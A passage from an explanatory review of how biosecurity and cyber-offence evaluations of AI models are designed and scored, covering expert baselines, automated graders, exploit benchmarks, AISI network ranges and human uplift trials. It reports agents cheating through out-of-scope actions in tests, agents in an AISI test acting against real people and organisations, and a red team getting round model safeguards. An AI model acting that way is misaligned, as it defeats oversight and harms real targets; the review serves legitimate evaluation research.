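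All-or-nothing scoring makes practical sense because one false belief about a procedure can ruin the whole experiment. It also rarely rewards lucky guesses. However, it gives a near miss the same score as a completely wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated an edit distance, which is the number of statements a solver would have to add or remove to match the key. If the true statements are A, C and E and the solver selects A, C and D, the distance is 2. One weakness of this measure is that a solver who selects nothing has a distance of only 1 whenever a question has a single true statement.

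Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. The company removed the sign before scoring. It did not separate refusals from errors on these three tests, so a model that refused to answer a pathogen question would appear not to know the answer.

### How experts set the baseline

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues. They had not seen the questions before, and SecureBio gave each expert only a subset of questions from their own area.

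Matching questions to each expert's speciality makes the human score as high as it reasonably can be. A specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the practical details of working with another, and would presumably do worse on the full test than on a tailored part of it. The models answer every question. Reflection AI also gave them no tools on the question tests, whereas the experts could search the web. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists even within their own specialities. The models therefore don't lead simply because scientists were asked about subjects they don't know.

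Other conditions put the experts at a disadvantage. They have only thirty minutes to diagnose a failed experiment, and they cannot ask a colleague, look at the samples or run a quick check, as they would in a real laboratory. A model that beats specialists under these conditions could not necessarily replace them in a laboratory.

Matching also means that different people answered different questions, so the expert baseline is not any one person's score on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues present 31% on the human pathogen test as the experts' score, while Reflection AI describes 31% as above the median expert's score. An average and a median can differ a lot when there are few experts and some are much better than the rest.

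The same study shows that the questions are hard for novices to answer even with web search. Novices with internet access and up to an hour and a half per question scored only about 5% on the virology test, not far above the score expected from tossing a coin for each of a question's five statements.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report who the human participants were, how they were recruited and encouraged to do their best, and how their test differed from the model's. Experts who receive the same fee for a hasty answer as for a careful one may put in less effort, and their lower scores would be easier for a model to beat.

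### Short answers and who marks them

Test designers increasingly write questions without answer options, because an attacker who asks a model for help doesn't supply a list of possible answers. OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's procedure questions in this form to make them harder and more realistic. Because the new test keeps the old name, *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses it as an example of a change that outsiders can't follow unless the company documents it.

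It is unclear how much harder open questions are than multiple-choice ones. Laurent and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points between LAB-Bench and its successor, but the answer format was not the only change. The new tasks also often require a model to find the right paper or open a file. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked which specialist software suits a given job, using both formats. Many models scored near 80% in either format. Their accuracy dropped when the same kind of question came inside a realistic research scenario, even for models that almost never refused. Here, the scenario seems to have added more difficulty than the lack of answer options.

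For World-Class Biology, experts wrote a marking guide for each question, listing what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it. Reflection AI then had three language models apply the guide and took the majority verdict. This is cheap and fast, but the three markers were also among the 13 models being compared, so each voted on its own answers. The majority rule limits the effect of that vote, since no model could pass its own answer unless another marker agreed.

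Models that mark answers need to be tested too. Lee and colleagues measured how accurate their automated markers were, whether each gave the same verdict when it marked an answer twice, and how well the markers agreed with one another. Agreement alone would not show that the markers are accurate, because several models could all mark confident-sounding answers too highly.

A program can score some design problems without a judge. Many different designs may be correct, so comparing each answer with a single reference design would not work. Laurent and colleagues instead wrote "verifier functions", which simulate the relevant laboratory step with the solver's design and check whether the result meets the specification.

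### Long problems and agent tasks

Real projects have many connected steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the next. Zhang and colleagues included a virology design problem with six parts, to be done in order over up to 13 hours. They gave the main scientific paper on the method to the human participants at the start, but not to the models. They think this made the exercise a test of interpreting a paper rather than finding the right literature, which may have hidden some of the help that models could give.

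*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) contains three biology tasks for agents. In one, the agent programs a laboratory robot to carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA. In another, it designs DNA pieces that will fit together. The third tests a dual-use design skill related to the safety checks on DNA orders. Each task corresponds to a step in a possible path to harm, but together they don't cover the whole path.

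The design principles favour scoring by program over human judgement, so that others can repeat the test and run it on many models. For the robot task, a program checks whether the code runs, the volumes are right and the steps happen correctly. The agent earns partial credit for each criterion it meets.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task on a real robot. They ran scripts from one model in three experiments with a harmless commercial kit, and all three produced the intended DNA. A person passed error messages back to the model until each script would load. The model did better than in the simulated version, where it could test its own code but did not always do so thoroughly.

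For the expert baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. Each had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it. To make sure nobody used AI, the researchers took screenshots during the work and compared the submissions with models' answers. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. Every model with a usable result scored above the median expert, and some had perfect scores on the robot task.

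Liu and colleagues give good reasons to think that these experts could have done better. A biologist who designs DNA pieces would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, rather than write new code. Several of the experts' errors were programming errors, even after the researchers had corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation. Early feedback might have led the experts to spend more time checking their work, but they received none. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that a different group would have produced a different baseline. Their result fits the claim that models are better than most biologists at coding for biology, but it is less convincing as a comparison of biological skill.

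Evaluators can also score the same agent task by different rules. Reflection AI used the DNA design task too, but applied a stricter standard, passing an attempt only if it met all four criteria. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%. Counting two more attempts that ran out of time as failures would lower the rate to 77%. Reflection AI also reports that Beam solved all ten problems at least once in three tries, a score of 100%. The suitable figure depends on the user. A novice who can't tell a good design from a bad one needs the first attempt to work, while an expert could pick the good one out of three.

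Refusals cause a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the average, so Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the DNA design task even though it refused more than half of the attempts. Several models refused every attempt at the dual-use task, so they have no score for it. Leaving refusals out estimates ability better than counting them as errors, as long as the remaining attempts are not just the easy ones.

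### When the options give away the answer

A well-known flaw of multiple-choice questions is that the wording of the options can reveal the answer. If the options are "freeze it", "boil it", "leave it in the sun", and "whisk it slowly into a fresh egg yolk", a reader who has not seen the question can guess that it is about separated mayonnaise and that the last option is correct. That option is longer and more specific than the others, which are implausible.

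Many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, gave three models the options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without the questions. All three models chose the correct option for 405 of them, or about 32%. If each model had guessed independently, all three would have been right about 1 time in 64, or on roughly 20 questions.

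A model that got those 405 right from the wording alone and guessed at the other 868 would score about 49%, almost double the 25% expected from guessing on every question. This would not explain the 78% to 86% that recent open models score, so most of their performance must come from something else.

*Deep Ignorance* removes the 405 questions and keeps the remaining 868 as a "robust" subset. This is simple and needs no further work from the experts who wrote the test, but it probably removes some sound questions too, since a model might pick the only scientifically sensible option because it knows the science.

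Questions with several true statements are harder to guess, because a solver can't find the answer by eliminating three bad options. The wording can still give clues, for example if false statements tend to contain words such as "always" and "never". Removing the options solves this problem, but then someone has to mark the answers.

### When experts disagree about the answer

The reliability of an answer key depends on how well experts agree on the answers. Two experienced biologists may blame a failed experiment on different things, and both may have good reasons. Laboratory practice varies between groups, and troubleshooting questions test knowledge that people acquire from their own experience.

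The usual remedy for flawed questions is review. WMDP's two checkers came from different organisations, which makes a question less likely to reflect one laboratory's habits. The tasks in *LABBench2* were reviewed and revised several times. For the questions about scientific literature, Laurent and colleagues told writers to make sure no other source contradicted the answer, and asked reviewers to check this again. For the procedure questions, they required a planted error that would cause an unambiguous failure, which left less room to dispute the answer.

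One set of questions asks about the quality of research, on which scientists often differ. To give each question a documented answer, the set uses published reviews in which a panel of experts explained why it had excluded a particular study, and the solver has to give the panel's reason. A solver who notices a different, equally serious fault in the study may still be marked wrong, so the test partly measures whether a model's judgment matches the panel's.

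Marking guides can have the same problem. When experts write a guide in advance, graders who follow it can't give proper credit for a good idea that none of those experts had. On the dual-use task in *ABC-Bench*, Reflection AI used a jury of models with a guide, and the jury often gave Beam little or no credit for approaches that the guide did not cover. Those scores may have been correct, since many of the approaches may not have worked.

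Stricter review that discards every question on which specialists disagree makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes some of the hardest cases, where judgement is most valuable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers describe how they produced and checked their marking criteria and state how often human markers agreed. Readers could then see how many of a model's apparent errors might be errors in the answer key.

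This matters for the virology test because the experts' average score of 22% could mean that the questions are hard or that the experts disagree with the key. Models from several companies match the key on more than half of the questions, which would be very unlikely if the answers were arbitrary. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but it is not conclusive because the models may have learned from the same publications as the people who wrote the questions.

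Even a small error rate in the answer key limits scores when solvers must get every statement in a question right. If the key is wrong about 3% of statements, and the errors are spread at random, only 86% of five-statement questions have a fully correct key. A virologist who judged every statement correctly would score 86%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the key's errors.

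## How tests of exploit development are built

Tests of exploit development mostly avoid arguments over answer keys because a program can check whether an exploit works on its target. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying" for this reason.

Repairs are harder to check than attacks because a repair may stop the one attack that the tester tried but leave similar attacks open, or it may switch off the feature that contained the flaw. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote 250 repair tasks, and each needed two automatic checks to confirm that the attacks now fail and that the software still does its job. They also reviewed every task by hand. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed both checks in 67% of its attempts. Most cyber tests measure attacking skill because attacks are much easier to score, so researchers know less about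 whether models can make software safe.

Early cyber tests relied on conversation and questions. AISI began in 2023 by probing models in chat, then moved to hacking puzzles and later to simulated attacks on whole networks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A program can score multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP, but a right answer shows only that the model knows something about exploits. Exploit developers work by trial and error, running a version, looking at how it failed and changing it. A model with a command line can do the same, so testers can watch it work instead of asking it questions.

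### The parts of one task

A task starts with a vulnerable program in a container, an isolated package that includes everything the program needs to run. Testers can make many identical copies and reset any copy that the agent breaks. They use a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, to test attacks on an operating system. The isolation also protects real systems, but it can fail. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

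The agent then gets instructions and some information about the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) supplies the program's source code, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it leaves out the developers' fix, which would point to the cause. Other designs include the fix, which makes the task easier.

Most agents get the tools a programmer would use, such as a compiler and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The score also depends on the program that connects the model to these tools. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two such programs on the same 25 Linux tasks. Given a working example of how to trigger each flaw, the model solved 19 tasks in one program and 10 in the other.

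Every test also needs a limit on how much the model can do. AISI explains that caps on steps, time, spending or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) keep tests affordable and comparable. Wang and colleagues allow two hours per task, while Jang and colleagues count calls to tools. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, allow 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They object to time limits because busy servers can slow a model down, and to spending limits because providers charge very different prices. Turns seem fairer for comparing models, but an attacker would care about hours and dollars, so testers should report those too, as Lee and Brumley do.

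The last part is the automatic check. In *ExploitGym*, each target contains a string, called a flag, that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The flag is newly generated, so the agent can't have memorised it from its training data. An agent that reports the flag has therefore run code with those privileges, but it may have done so by a different method from the one the test was meant to measure.

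Wang and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. They tested two such judges on 58 attempts that human experts had labelled. One agreed with the experts every time, and the other made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used a different flaw.

Some agents break the rules of the test. AISI defines cheating as out-of-scope action, and every model it checked for this attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs for five models. A program that only looks for the right string would count some of these runs as successes, so testers also have to review what the agent did.

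### Puzzles and crashes

The least realistic tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, which hackers also use for training and competitions. Someone builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a flag in it. Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles, was an early standard test for language models. The format is cheap and safe, but real software is much larger, and an attacker can't know in advance that it has a way in, as every puzzle does.

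Models have improved quickly at these puzzles. AISI sorts its own set by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to an expert's ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public, succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level.

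Reproduction tests use real flaws in real software. According to Lee and Brumley, CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program. The best score they cite from the original study is 20%. Models have since become good enough at this that Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs missing from their own benchmark, then checked them by hand.

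Automated checks can easily detect a crash, but causing one is a modest achievement. For years, automated tools have found crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs, which requires no understanding of the crashes they find. An attacker usually wants the program to keep running and do something for them, and a fault that causes a crash doesn't necessarily make that possible.

### Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

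*ExploitGym*, published in May 2026, gives an agent an input that triggers a software flaw and tests whether the agent can turn it into an exploit that runs code. Reproduction tests stop at finding such an input. The 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do).

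In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder to write. The companies turned off the filters that normally block requests for exploits. Each agent had one attempt at each task.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the intended flaw | Still working with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
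| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The first two columns differ because agents often exploited a flaw other than the intended one. Usually they came across a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. Occasionally an agent decided the intended flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended flaw because this makes models easier to compare. The flag count seems at least as relevant for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to care which flaw worked.

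Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that an agent had already solved, this time with defences in place, and Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 exploits to 45. That number is still worrying, because real software relies on these defences. They worked less well in the browser engine, where 17 of the model's 38 exploits survived, than in ordinary applications, where 25 of 107 did.

The percentage of tasks solved is hard to interpret because some flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many tasks have a solution. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks. Across all the experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, the agents solved 239 different tasks, so Mythos Preview's share of the solvable tasks is between 17% and 66%. One advantage of having no complete set of solutions is that models can't have learned all the answers from the internet.

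More time would also have raised the best score. Given six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. A short test would have understated the difference between the two models.

The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic co-authors designed the benchmark. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, and only one judge reviewed its attempts, the one that had made the two mistakes. If that judge wrongly approved exploits at the same rate here, about five of the 157 should not have been counted, which would not change the ranking.

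### What a ladder of partial successes adds

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to an agent that never found the flaw and one that stopped just short of a complete exploit. Lee and Brumley, whose study also appeared in May 2026, instead score 16 separate achievements in five groups. The groups form a ladder:

1. The agent's code reaches the faulty part of the program.
2. It makes the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one, for instance by crashing it.
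3. It gains some control over memory, but only inside the protective barrier around the browser engine.
4. It gains access to memory outside that barrier.
5. It takes control of what the program does next and finally runs code of the attacker's choosing.

Lee and Brumley number the groups in the opposite order, with 1 as the highest. Their tasks use 41 known flaws in V8, with all the usual defences turned on. The agent is shown the developers' fix for each flaw, so the lowest level mostly tests whether it can understand that fix.

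A program checks every rung. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the program puts a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. The program repeats the test three times with different values and a different memory layout, and the exploit has to pass each time. In the main experiment, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory location, which the agent had guessed or seen earlier. None earned credit for it, because the location changed between rounds.

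Each model had three attempts at every flaw. A rung counts as reached in the table if any attempt reached it. The table also splits the top group in two.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the barrier | Access outside it | Took control of the program | Ran chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
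| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of these models would score zero if the test counted only the last column, but the ladder distinguishes them by how far they got. Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered the flaw, while three of the others often gained some control and then failed at the barrier. GPT-5.5 got past the barrier on two flaws, and it reached the top rung on one when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software.

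Scoring partial progress towards an exploit is useful as an early warning. If models are getting stuck just before a difficult step, a modest improvement could produce a sudden jump in complete exploits, and a pass-or-fail score would give no sign of this beforehand. Partial progress also matters because a skilled attacker might be able to finish an exploit that a model left half done, even if a novice could not.

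Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lack the reasoning ability to pass the barrier and that extra turns would not help much, because failed attempts stopped at many different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit. This is suggestive, but an agent can also stop early because it wrongly concludes that the task is impossible, as Wang and colleagues often saw Claude Opus 4.7 do. In Lee and Brumley's experiment, prompts to keep going raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the barrier from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in technical failures.

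Experts can misjudge what a model can do. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an exploit using an approach that Lee and another specialist had discussed and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably.

### Exploits for operating-system kernels

Wang and colleagues regard success against kernels as an especially important sign of advanced skill. A kernel runs many things at once, so its behaviour is harder to predict. A failed attack also tends to crash the whole machine and leave little evidence of what went wrong. In their tests, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

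A September 2026 study by Jang and colleagues tests an earlier stage of kernel attacks. Its 45 tasks use 40 known flaws, 20 in Linux and 20 in Windows. The agent has to achieve one of five effects that attackers combine into an exploit, such as reading or changing a protected value, but does not have to take over the machine. Each attempt runs in an isolated virtual machine, and a program outside the agent's control checks for the exact effect. Jang and colleagues tried the Linux checks on 108 prepared cases, including attempts to fool the checks, and every result was correct.

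The best combination was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code software. With a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. When it also had a reference program that demonstrated the flaw, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks, so much of the difficulty was in triggering the flaw. Even with the reference program, many agents could crash the kernel but could not produce the precise effect required.

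The Windows tasks required a different effect from the Linux tasks and differed in the tools, the available source code and the number of permitted tool calls. Jang and colleagues point out that, because of these differences, it would be a mistake to conclude that Windows is much safer than Linux.

The same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded at only 1 of the 193 kernel tasks in *ExploitGym*, even though it again had an input that triggered the flaw. Producing one useful effect is evidently much easier than building a complete exploit, at least within two hours. The choice of flaws may also explain part of the gap, since Jang and colleagues picked flaws that could produce the required effect.

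Percentages from the three studies are not comparable, because the conditions differ so much:

| | *ExploitGym* | *ExploitBench* | Kernel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 898 | 41 | 45 |
| Help with the flaw | Triggering input | The repair | The repair, plus a demonstration in the easier version |
| Limit per attempt | 2 hours | 300 turns | 200 calls (Linux) or 300 (Windows) |
| Attempts | 1 | 3 | 1 |
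| Goal | Run code with forbidden privileges | Climb as far as possible, up to running chosen code | One useful effect |
| Best result | 157 (17%) | 18 at the top (44%) | 31 (69%) with a demonstration |

The number of attempts makes a large difference to the results. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the Linux tasks, again with the demonstration. It solved 8 to 13 of the 25 tasks in each run, and 21 different tasks across all five. An attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an exploit has worked would be closer to the higher figure.

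### Attacks on a simulated network

An exploit is usually one part of an attack, so testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to see whether an agent can link many steps together. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and take the data. The task has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

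An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain. If it had a 90% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9^32). It would need a success rate of just over 96% per step to finish 30% of the time, and just over 98% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often try again, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

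AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser measure that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. As on the exploit ladder, a model gets credit for partial progress.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs were 32 steps each, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's lead therefore came largely from the three runs it completed.

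The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a rise at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

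Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", at first in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's May figure was 3 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. The range is therefore approaching saturation about three months after a model first completed it.

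The token budget also has a large effect on results. AISI lets agents use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no tested model solved the range with fewer than 30 million. With a cap of 10 million, every attempt would have failed, giving the false impression that no model could carry out the attack.

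### How AISI turns human working time into a score

Success rates are hard to compare across years because the tasks keep changing. AISI also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the crossword puzzles that take an expert 30 minutes, 70% of those that take two hours and 30% of those that take eight hours. Its 80% horizon is the puzzle length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Here that is about one hour, which is halfway between 30 minutes and two hours on a scale where each equal step doubles the time. By the same method, its 50% horizon is about four hours. In practice, testers use many tasks to estimate the whole curve of success rate against task length.

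For its cyber version, AISI uses its own self-contained tasks rather than its ranges, because it has only two ranges. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

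AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it almost three times as long after a year. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

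The measure had nearly reached its limit by then. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so it can't be calculated for a model that solves even the longest tasks every time. AISI keeps the token limit low partly to avoid this problem, since success rates without that limit are too high to calculate a horizon.

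The published horizons therefore understate what recent models can do. They are still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but "16 minutes" and later figures are not upper limits on the length of job a model can manage. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of posts included no newer estimate of the cyber time horizon.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, and these may be easy for a model. AISI defends the measure as more objective than the alternatives, and notes that METR's figures for general software work gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The agreement offers some reassurance, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because the tasks require overlapping skills and many of the models come from the same companies.

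### Defenders, unfamiliar targets and the attacker's costs

AISI's ranges have no defenders, and an agent can set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Its remedy is to build harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. This should also help with saturation, because a model that completes an undefended network every time might still fail when someone is trying to stop it. The automatic defences in *ExploitBench*, which are the same ones that protect real browsers, are a partial substitute, but they don't detect an attack and adapt to it.

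Most of these tests also tell the agent where to look. A real attacker may not have the source code or know which version of a program the target runs, and may have to find a flaw that nobody has reported. Lee and Brumley also do not require the agent to make an exploit reliable on machines that differ from the test machine, or to turn it into something an attacker could deploy. They warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

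There are reasonable replies to this objection. Attackers do use known flaws, because many people are slow to install security updates, and for those attacks the information in the tests is realistic. The agents in *ExploitGym* that found a different flaw without being asked also showed some ability to deal with the unknown, though they had the source code. AISI went further in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, where its engineers had models look for mistakes in the setup of the institute's own cloud computers. This working system is a more natural target than one built as a test, but the exercise was for defenders and had the owner's permission.

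Lukošiūtė and Swanda complained that studies left out cost, and recent ones have begun to report it. In Lee and Brumley's test, an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. At that rate, three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400, including failed attempts, for each flaw on which the model reached the top rung. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The expense would not deter a serious criminal group that could get access to such a model.

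Weaker models cost even less to run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimates for two models that anyone can download were $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

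These figures cover only the cost of computing. An attacker also has to pick a victim, get into the network, avoid arrest and find a way to profit, and none of the tests measures the cost of those steps.

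## Trials that give people a model for written and computer tasks

Most published trials of uplift in people use written plans, test questions or programming tasks, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

### How a trial runs

Researchers first decide whose uplift they want to measure. They usually identify novices from what applicants say about themselves, and look for a doctorate and laboratory experience in specialists. Sensitive tasks may also require background checks, and OpenAI vetted everyone in its trial.

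In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each person to work either with the model or without it. With enough people, talent and prior knowledge should be spread evenly across the two groups. In a within-subjects design, each person does some tasks with the model and others without it. This needs fewer people because researchers compare each participant with themselves, but what participants learn from the model can carry over to the tasks they do alone. For example, if the task is to date old photographs, someone who learns from the model on Monday how hats changed over the decades can use that knowledge when working alone on Tuesday, which will make the model look less helpful than it was.

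People in the control arm must not use a model, which is hard to ensure now that search engines show AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues told their controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out, and logged every request to the models on their own platform. They could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere. But most people doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for high scores, so they had little reason to cheat. They also had less reason to try hard than a real attacker would have. OpenAI instead had supervisors watch its participants during live sessions.

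Graders should not know which answers came from people with a model, since knowing could influence the marks, but this is difficult to hide completely. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader might guess which answers were theirs. Participants always know whether they have a model, because no placebo exists for a chatbot. Those who expect the model to help may work with more confidence, and those without it may give up sooner.

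### RAND's red teams

RAND published one of the first trials of this kind in January 2024, using models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who posed as hostile groups and planned a biological attack. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone used to language models. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two models, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

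Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave a first score on their own, met to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of score into one:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. A street festival plan that scored 8 for music and 2 for crowd safety would get 4, while the ordinary average would be 5.

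The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, those with LLM A 3.64 and those with LLM B 2.96. Overall, the teams with models scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team's plan reached the part of the scale that RAND labelled satisfactory.

RAND's statistics imply that, with a model, scores changed by between roughly -1.2 and +0.8 points (95% confidence interval). The trial is some evidence against a large improvement in planning, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a gap six times as large as the difference RAND was trying to measure.

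Refusals also affected the result. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the web. One team said it was hard to use "even as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily, but having to check its answers slowed its users down. One of the teams most satisfied with LLM B received the lowest score of the 12. The trial tested both models with their safeguards working, so it is much weaker evidence of what they could have done for someone who had removed the safeguards.

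RAND added three more teams to explore this. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15, even though they had a model. The third team was skilled at getting round safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. However, only four experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, the team seems to have succeeded because it read published research carefully, not because it had a model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model.

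RAND's publicity made the broader claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the trial had tested only planning. He also pointed out that RAND did not name the models, which makes the result hard to apply to any others. Both criticisms seem right. RAND is more careful in the report itself, where it says that it did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

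RAND has also published the opposite view. Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* to argue that models can already guide motivated users. Later models may well have been more capable than those of 2023, but examples of guidance cannot show how much better people do with a model than without one.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

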